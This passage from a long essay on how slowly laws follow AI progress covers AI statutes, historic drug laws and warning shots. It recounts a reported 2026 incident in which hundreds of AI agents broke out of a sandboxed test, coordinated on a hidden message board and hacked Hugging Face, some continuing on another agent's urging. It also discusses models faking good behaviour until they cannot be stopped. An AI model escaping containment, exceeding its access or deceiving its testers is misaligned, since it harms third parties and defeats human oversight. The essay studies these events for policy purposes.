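| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
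| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |
| California: SB 53 | Proposal of SB 1047, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Proposal, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois: audits under SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 |
| California: SB 243 on companion chatbots | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | January 2026 | 14 |
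| US Take It Down Act: criminal penalties | First reports of sexual deepfakes, December 2017 | May 2025 | 89 |

The European Union's AI Act is the slowest of the laws that anticipated harm, and also by far the broadest. It took 39 months from proposal to publication, partly because ChatGPT was released during that time and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them by 16 months.

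Technical standards were one of the reasons. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, records that the European Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. The institutional lag therefore includes the time committees take to write standards, as well as the time Parliament takes to legislate.

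Postponement was much quicker. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and legislators had adopted it by mid-2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands in place. People worried about the adaptation window have a different objection. The delay nominally gives rule-makers more time, but AI capability keeps growing in the meantime, so the harm is more likely to arrive before the rules take effect.

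American states have moved faster with narrower laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its sponsor then introduced SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

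New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after only about three months. Most of the 22 months came afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Companies then had nine more months to prepare. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews links the weakening of the bill to pressure from the technology industry. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits of large developers. Its law takes effect in 2027, according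 to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028.

The deepfake case shows how long a harm can go without a national law even when nobody doubts its cause. In December 2017 journalists reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 Virginia made it a crime to share such images. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes from 2018 onwards, but none against sexual deepfakes became law until the Take It Down Act in 2025. By then apps had made the technique so easy that schoolboys were using it on classmates, and the issue had become hard to ignore because some of the girls and their parents had gone to Washington to ask for a law. The act gave platforms another year before they had to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

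### Why some laws come quickly

Two American drug laws came much faster. In autumn 1937 a company in Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a sweet-tasting poison. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law didn't require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. About eight months later, President Roosevelt signed a law that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

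Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz warned that it was causing severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better data. The Washington Post reported her refusal in July 1962. By October Congress had passed amendments that tightened the rules on drug testing and required proof that drugs worked.

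A popular explanation for this speed is that legislators respond to a shock by passing a bill that somebody has already drafted. This idea owes much to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in and around federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A law becomes possible when they come together, for example after a disaster or an election, but this "policy window" soon closes. People rarely have time to develop a new proposal before it does, so they push the one they already have.

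Both drug laws fit this account fairly well. A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. But the drafts explain when the laws passed better than they explain what the laws contained. Earlier versions of the 1938 law did not require drugs to be shown safe before sale, and legislators added that requirement because of the deaths. Kefauver's bill was largely about high prices. Congress removed most of that part and kept, among other things, a requirement to prove effectiveness, which would not have dealt with the danger of thalidomide.

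SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, fits less well. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, dates its introduction to 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, so there is no sign that a bill already existed and was waiting for a shock. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* shows that the bill had already reached the second chamber by the time Raine's parents sued in August. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, then wrote to every legislator about Raine's death. The California Senate's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* gives the final votes in September as 59 to 1 and 33 to 3. The letter may have helped, but given those margins, the bill would probably have passed without it.

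SB 243's modest demands are at least as good an explanation. Operators must keep sexual content from minors, remind them that they are talking to a machine, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts it among the first few laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections designed for minors. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage them to harm themselves. Both bills were ready and responded to the same deaths. Legislators have since considered another bill to extend SB 243's protections, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

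There are clearer exceptions in both directions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without any AI catastrophe. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, yet a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate four months later, although most senators supported it. Such failures fit Kingdon's account if the politics weren't right, but then the account is much better at explaining laws afterwards than at predicting them. The drug laws are also famous partly because they passed quickly.

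A weaker version of the claim seems right, namely that after a shock, a bill that is already drafted and that powerful opponents can tolerate has a good chance of becoming law within a year. People can draft a bill long before the harm it addresses occurs. Slower growth in AI capability would give them more time to do so, but this would help only if somebody used the time.

### Legislating too early or too late

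In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks AI might reach that level in only one or two more years if the present trend continues.

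But Amodei also defends Anthropic's earlier reluctance to support binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, people could foresee that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, but not how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. He says that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy had the same problem. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while the policy left out some of the largest risks. A statute is also much harder to revise than a company's policy.

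Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter rules later. Amodei now thinks it is time for stricter rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. He wants independent testers to check powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and wants the government to be able to block a model that fails.

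Waiting for definite evidence adds to the delay because the institutional lag starts only once the evidence is in. If Congress had taken up Amodei's proposal in June 2026 and moved as fast as New York did, the rules would be in force in April 2028. By his estimate, the country of geniuses could well exist by then. He concedes that early government actions are already at least a year behind.

The plan to gather evidence through transparency also ran late. When Amodei declared that the risks were clear, California's law had been in force for five months, and those of New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. He changed his mind because of a model his own company had built, which he would have known about without any law.

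SB 1047 also seems unlikely to have targeted the wrong dangers. It covered weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious damage by models acting with little human oversight, which are close to three of the four dangers Amodei listed two years later. It also required annual independent audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois will have them. Amodei's worry may still hold for the details, since the tests that seemed sensible in 2024 might have been the wrong ones. He had mixed feelings about the bill at the time, and as the head of a company that any such law would regulate, he also has an interest in how strict it is.

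An early law can help with harms no one has predicted if it makes companies look for them. The 1938 drug law required manufacturers to show the FDA that any new drug was safe, rather than singling out the poison that had killed people the year before. That requirement gave Kelsey the power to hold back thalidomide more than twenty years later, although no one in 1938 could have foreseen that drug. Amodei's proposal for testing works on a similar principle. The EU's original proposal instead sorted AI systems largely by what people used them for, which was awkward for a model with many uses.

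General rules of this kind have drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others attributed the fall to a shortage of good research ideas. Amodei complains that approval still typically takes seven or eight years, and fears that regulators could not cope if AI produced many more promising drugs. A law that a society rushes through after a shock may stay in force for a long time, even if it works badly.

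### From a law in force to a law enforced

New York's RAISE Act shows how much work remains after a governor signs a law. In September 2026, nine months after signing the original bill, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the office that will oversee the law. The office will register developers, receive their incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, and publish a yearly review (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, about six weeks before the law takes effect, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a developer could treat as a minor expense because the law covers only companies with annual revenue above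 $500 million.

The federal government may also get in the way. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if New York won, a company might put off expensive changes until the case was over.

SB 243 relies partly on families suing operators that break the law. They can sue only after a violation has injured them, and they need money or a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Operators don't have to start reporting to the state on how they handle suicidal users until July 2027, eighteen months after the law took effect. School rules can have similar gaps. Days before term began in New York City, teachers still didn't know exactly which tools the new ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

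The 1962 drug amendments took far longer to enforce than to pass. Congress passed them within a year of Lenz's warning. They required proof of effectiveness for drugs already on the market as well as new ones, so the FDA had to review everything it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had dealt with more than 3,400 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective, but it had still not quite finished.

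## When an accident works as a warning

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed disasters that killed or disabled many people. A *warning shot* is a limited accident or misuse that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act, so it would teach a similar lesson with less harm. People who favour slower AI progress often count on such events. A longer adaptation window should contain more warning shots if they are common, but the extra time is worth much less if they are rare or people ignore them.

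Most of this debate was abstract. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company, and OpenAI itself called the attack a warning shot, so the arguments can now be compared with a real case.

### What an event needs to work as a warning

An event has to come early enough to work as a warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. The warning came in time because the damage was still reversible. A pandemic that somebody caused with an AI model's help might come too late, since governments could spend the next two years on hospitals and food supplies while developers carried on building models.

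For an accident to work as a warning, people also have to feel its effects. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. A less sophisticated attack in May 2021 made a much bigger impression. Criminals broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol.

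A development has less effect as a warning when it happens in small steps. Ukraine went from using small drones against soldiers in 2024 to capturing a position with machines alone in April 2026, and no single step caused an international outcry. Surprise also matters, because people mostly revise their beliefs when something happens that they had thought impossible or remote. After years of news about hacking, the next attack on a water company would probably have to be much worse than earlier ones, or show AI doing something new, to change many minds.

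People must also connect the harm with AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and a virus that somebody designed with a model's help might carry no trace of the model. The best evidence might be in an AI company's records, and the company would prefer not to find it.

Even a clear connection may not lead to restraint. The Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded NASA and passed a law to fund science education. Americans responded to an alarming technology by building more of it. An AI cyberattack could also speed up AI development, since defenders would want better models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

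Somebody also needs a response ready and the power to carry it out. Within three weeks of the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours. It could move that fast because it already had legal authority over pipeline security.

That makes seven conditions: the event must be timely, felt, sudden, surprising and traceable to AI, it must push people towards restraint, and a response must be ready. If an accident had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have only a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. With five such accidents, the chance that at least one met them all would be 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the conditions aren't really independent, but the calculation suggests that a single accident is an unreliable warning and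 that a series is more reliable. However, the fifth accident will surprise people less than the first, so later accidents are less likely to meet all seven conditions.

### Why people may miss the warning

Some campaigners for a halt to AI development argue that a disaster warns only people who already have a way to understand it. A medical case supports them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Doctors saw the injuries, but hospitals didn't know about each other's cases, and the manufacturer told one hospital that the machine could not have caused the damage. The manufacturer trusted its software and looked for faults in the hardware. Only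 after a hospital in Texas had a second overdose did its physicist and the machine's operator reproduce the error and explain the accidents there.

The first few accidents had warned almost nobody, because few of the people involved thought software could do such a thing. An AI accident might cause the same confusion. Different victims would hear different explanations, the developer's lawyers would offer their own, and much of the public would lose interest before investigators agreed. On this view, campaigners have to explain the danger before the accident. The release of ChatGPT supports this view in an unusual way. It injured nobody, but it alarmed some people who had firm views about what computers could not do, and they changed their plans as a result.

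Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, are more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with present methods would cause human extinction. They point out that models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people had paid little attention. Each case was rare or contrived, and later attempts were no longer news. They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to capability. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage, so there may be no unambiguous warning until it is too late.

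They expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly weak system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Their main precedent for such a mistake is Covid-19. Some biologists had long worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadlier. The pandemic killed millions and may have started in a laboratory, yet most countries let the research continue.

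Covid-19 is a weaker precedent than it looks. Scientists never settled whether a laboratory was involved, so the pandemic doesn't meet the condition that the cause be known. It shows that governments can ignore a possible cause, which is itself a problem, but it doesn't show how they would treat a proven one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a society could react strongly to an AI accident and still not know how to prevent the next one. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace it to a probable fault in the wiring and to the pure oxygen in the cabin, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Nobody designs the inner workings of an AI model the way engineers design a spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually trains it further until the behaviour becomes rare.

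### Why a deceptive system may give no warning

This assumes that something visible goes wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", a case in which nothing does. Suppose a system has goals its developers would reject, and understands that they would retrain it if they found out. Its best strategy is to behave well while it is weak and act on its real goals only once nobody can stop it.

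Good behaviour in tests is very weak evidence of safety if a deceptive system would behave just as well. If a safe system passes 99 tests in 100, and a deceptive one does too because it can predict what the testers want, even a thousand such results would not change the odds that the system is safe. The developers would need other evidence, such as from inspecting the model's internal workings.

The usual reply is that waiting would be difficult for a real model. Companies replace their models every few months, so a system that waits may never get another chance, and its successor may have different goals. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one might be an expert hacker but a poor judge of whether it would get caught. Companies run huge numbers of copies, and only one of them needs to misjudge its chances. If capability grows gradually, there should be a period when some systems are ready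 to try something dangerous but too weak to succeed.

This reply seems right about many systems, but it overlooks that the failures people see will come disproportionately from models that are bad at hiding them. If developers train away whatever failures they catch, the resulting models may misbehave less or may only get caught less often, and these outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside.

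Preparation could make ambiguous events more useful as warnings. A company or regulator can decide in advance that a certain event, such as a model reaching the internet without permission during a test, will stop training until an outside expert has investigated. People can then argue about how serious such an event would be before a release date is at stake. But people who expect warnings may be tempted to exaggerate weak ones, and if they do so too often, others will stop listening.

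### Which of these arguments depend on pace

Suppose that, at the present pace of progress, AI systems attempt dangerous things but fail for six months, and that the public learns of one such failure a year on average. If these failures arrive at random, the chance that the public learns of at least one in *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/12). Suppose also that society needs four months after a warning to do anything useful. Halving the pace of progress lengthens the six-month period to twelve months.

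| | Present pace (6 months) | Half the pace (12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one warning | 39% | 63% |
| Chance of a warning with at least four months left | 15% | 49% |

In the second row, the slowdown more than triples the chance of a warning that comes early enough to act on, so it helps far more there than in the first row. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever the response takes up most of the original period.

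A slowdown would help against the kind of system Bostrom describes, which hides that it is dangerous, only if researchers used the time to develop better ways of inspecting models. It would also do little about people who draw the wrong lesson from an accident, unless campaigners and officials used the time to explain the danger in advance.

Slower progress also has a drawback that its supporters seldom mention. It spreads failures out, so each one differs less from the one before, and people get used to them. Faster progress would produce fewer but more startling warnings. On balance, more time still looks better, because a startling warning is of little use to people who don't have time to act on it.

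### Near misses that make people bolder

Organisations such as airlines and armies have always had to learn about disasters from very few examples. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes how they can do this. An organisation can learn more from a single event by recording many aspects of it and having people with different interests interpret it. It can also study near misses and imagined events as if they were part of its history.

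But near misses support two opposite lessons. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline may conclude that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them. According to the paper, the members of an organisation can also agree on an account of an event, and act on it consistently for years, even though it is wrong.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which lesson people take from near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded without trouble, a fault appeared but the spacecraft survived by luck, or the same fault destroyed it. People rated the lucky manager about as highly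 as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and both well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover when there was some chance of a damaging storm. Those who also read that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were much more willing to drive on than those who saw only the same forecast. The earlier escapes seem to have made them feel safer, although the stated risk was the same.

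Later work with Matthew Cronin found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who heard that a house had come through earlier hurricanes undamaged became less inclined to insure it. If they also heard that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, this effect disappeared or reversed. The choices were hypothetical, with little at stake, and a company dealing with an outage has many other things to think about. But the results suggest that an AI accident that ends with "no customer data affected" could leave people calmer than if they had never heard of it.

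### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of a hacking test it ran on several of its models in the summer of 2026. The models ran as agents with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found ways onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. From 10 July, they used login details they had found online to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained some private data.

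No human had directed them to do this, and it didn't improve their scores. Almost all the tasks they discussed during the attack were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to join in. Others had the same doubts but carried on after another agent told them to go ahead.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Early reports, such as *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), described a single agent. Within three days, other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

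For five weeks, the first reports of the attack on Hugging Face left readers with a figure that understated the number of attackers by a factor of several hundred. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their findings appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

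OpenAI had also had internal warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the system they were using to communicate. Security staff repaired it, accidentally erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI says that the leaders of the repair had not understood what the board was. This differs a little from the complacency in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, because those leaders didn't know they had had a narrow escape. The team that had the relevant facts was not the one with the authority to stop the tests.

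These agents attacked before they were strong enough to win, which supports the view that weaker systems will fail visibly first. But they were trying to get high test scores and made little effort to look harmless, so we can learn little from the attack about a system that would make that effort.

OpenAI's findings also partly answer the comparison with Apollo 1. OpenAI identified patterns in training and testing that had contributed to the behaviour, such as rewarding agents for cheating and giving them impossible tasks with no safe way to stop. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This goes beyond telling the model to behave, but it explains only what made the behaviour more likely. Engineers could not identify the part of the model that produced it.

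The attack met most of the conditions for a warning shot. It was sudden, it surprised many people in the industry, and the developer confirmed within days that its AI was responsible. But it lacked an effect that ordinary people could feel. Nobody was hurt, and no service that the public depends on stopped working.

### Nineteen weeks of responses

The table counts from 21 July, when the public learned that AI agents were behind the attack, and rounds to the nearest week.

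| Date in 2026 | Weeks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 1 | Fortune reports that AI companies want the government to step in |
| 18 August | 4 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new safeguards |
| 9 September | 7 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules; news of a resignation at Anthropic |
| 20 September | 9 | OpenAI begins a second pause, which lasts until 1 October |
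| 28 September | 10 | OpenAI delays a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 8 October | 11 | AP-NORC publishes a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults say AI is developing too fast |
| 30 November | 19 | British Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement on human control of AI |

OpenAI's practice changed first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed such work again case by case. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor much more of its training and testing, which adds roughly a fifth to the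 computing needed for the monitored work.

OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the attack. On 7 August it concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that this policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI told reporters its safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the credit therefore belongs to a commitment that OpenAI wrote down before it knew which model would trigger it, and preparation of this sort makes a company more likely to act on an ambiguous event.

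The second pause followed a failure much like the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a research model had gained limited internet access, so August's safeguards had not been enough. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. Three days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI wasn't satisfied with how well it stayed within its instructions.

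Other decisions went the opposite way. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed its models' risks, soon after disclosing the attack. OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere, but the timing was strange. Around the start of September, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and neither stopped all of the company's development.

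The lesson was also weaker at other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. This may be true, but March and his co-authors would also lead us to expect such a claim, since a company can treat a rival's accident as proof of its own competence.

### Calls to slow down

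Many people inside the industry took the attack seriously. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026). At an OpenAI all-staff meeting, Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this caution to resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. By late September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

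The companies mostly wanted somebody else to organise a slowdown. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, so they asked for neutral guidance backed by the government, as Fortune (2026) reported eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. The American government refused. "We can't pause," a Treasury official replied, because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Trump did agree with President Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that he then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", since it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. The accident persuaded some company leaders to ask for a slowdown, but it did not change the government's view that slowing down was the danger.

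The attack's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. In the AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent of adults said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys it compared.

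But Americans felt much the same before the attack. In July 2023, when YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 72 per cent already preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. The two polls asked different questions, so the change from 72 to 64 per cent means little, but the attack can hardly have created a majority that existed three years earlier. If it had an effect, it probably changed how much people cared, which neither figure measures. People also had other reasons for concern by October, including jobs and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Opinion also differs between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

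Burnham spoke last, saying that humans must always keep control of AI and warning that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. He has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law. His speech came nineteen weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and several other incidents happened in between, so it was probably not a response to that attack alone.

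### What had become binding by December

Congress had passed no mandatory safety rules for frontier models by 5 December, although OpenAI had asked it to act before the end of its session. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois all began before the attack. OpenAI's pauses and monitoring rules were voluntary.

The attack may have helped some bills that already existed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature. They covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots for young people and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. California's deadline for introducing bills falls in February, so the four bills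 arose from earlier worries. The state's new laws normally take effect on 1 January, so even a bill the governor signed in September would ordinarily not take effect until 2027.

A bill written in response to the attack would take longer. California's legislature finished its session at the end of August, less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and only days after METR's findings. A new bill would therefore have to go through the 2027 session and would normally take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after the attack.

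Nineteen weeks is too short a time to conclude that legislators missed the warning. Even the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, which people remember as fast, took longer than that to pass after the first reports of harm. The Colonial Pipeline attack led to a binding order within three weeks only because an agency already had the authority to issue one. No American agency had comparable authority over how AI companies train their models.

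The attack worked as a warning, mainly for the company that caused it and for people who were already worried. OpenAI changed its practice within days and paused training within weeks, and industry leaders began to say openly that they wanted to slow down, but the law did not change. This is one mild case, and an accident that cut off somebody's electricity might have moved Congress faster. But the difference in speed matters if the next accident is worse. OpenAI released a more capable model about six weeks after it disclosed the attack, and a new California law would take more than ten times as long. Slower progress would narrow that gap, and so would giving an agency the power to stop a dangerous training run before the next accident, which would help even if progress did not slow.

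## The internet: fast repair of visible failures, slow change elsewhere

People are still responding to the Hugging Face attack, but the public has used the internet for more than thirty years, long enough to trace several of its harms from the first warning to a working remedy. Engineers repaired some of the damage within days, while other harms continued for two decades before a serious law took effect.

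### How fast people took it up

Americans have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. The start dates are April 1995 for the internet, when the American government fully opened the network to commercial traffic, and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released. About 20 per cent of Americans used the internet by its second year and 60 per cent by its seventh, and reaching 90 per cent took roughly two more decades. The paper's published version reports that 45 per cent of adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the same surveys, puts the share at 60.8 per cent in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

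Cost explains part of the difference. In 1997 a household needed a computer, a modem and a monthly subscription to get online, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. The internet figures also cover people of all ages. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) included pensioners and found that only about half of adults used chatbots.

The curves also don't show how much people use a technology. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe may count the same as a programmer who uses one all day. In August 2026, 40.5 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.3 per cent of working hours. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, gives slightly higher figures for May, 45.2 and 6.3 per cent, though the drop may be noise. Bick, Blandin and colleagues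 (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of the workers in most occupations use it. But frequent use seems to be growing. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 to 19 per cent between March and August 2026.

The curves also don't show that the technology itself is changing. Email did much the same job in 2002 as in 1997, but the chatbots of 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, so experience with older chatbots may be of little help in predicting the harms of newer ones.

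### The Morris worm, 1988

The internet had its first large security failure more than six years before the adoption curve begins, when it connected only about 60,000 machines. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It destroyed no data, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they could run nothing else. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* estimates that it reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines.

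Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped fight the worm and wrote an almost hourly account of it. He first mistook it for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. By then programmers at Berkeley had published a partial fix, less than 12 hours after the worm was first noticed, and by that evening they had written patches for all the flaws it used. Getting the fix to people was harder. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 a.m., but the network was so clogged that the warning took more than a day to spread. Many universities disconnected their machines for safety, which also cut them off from the instructions. Even so, most machines were back online by 8 November.

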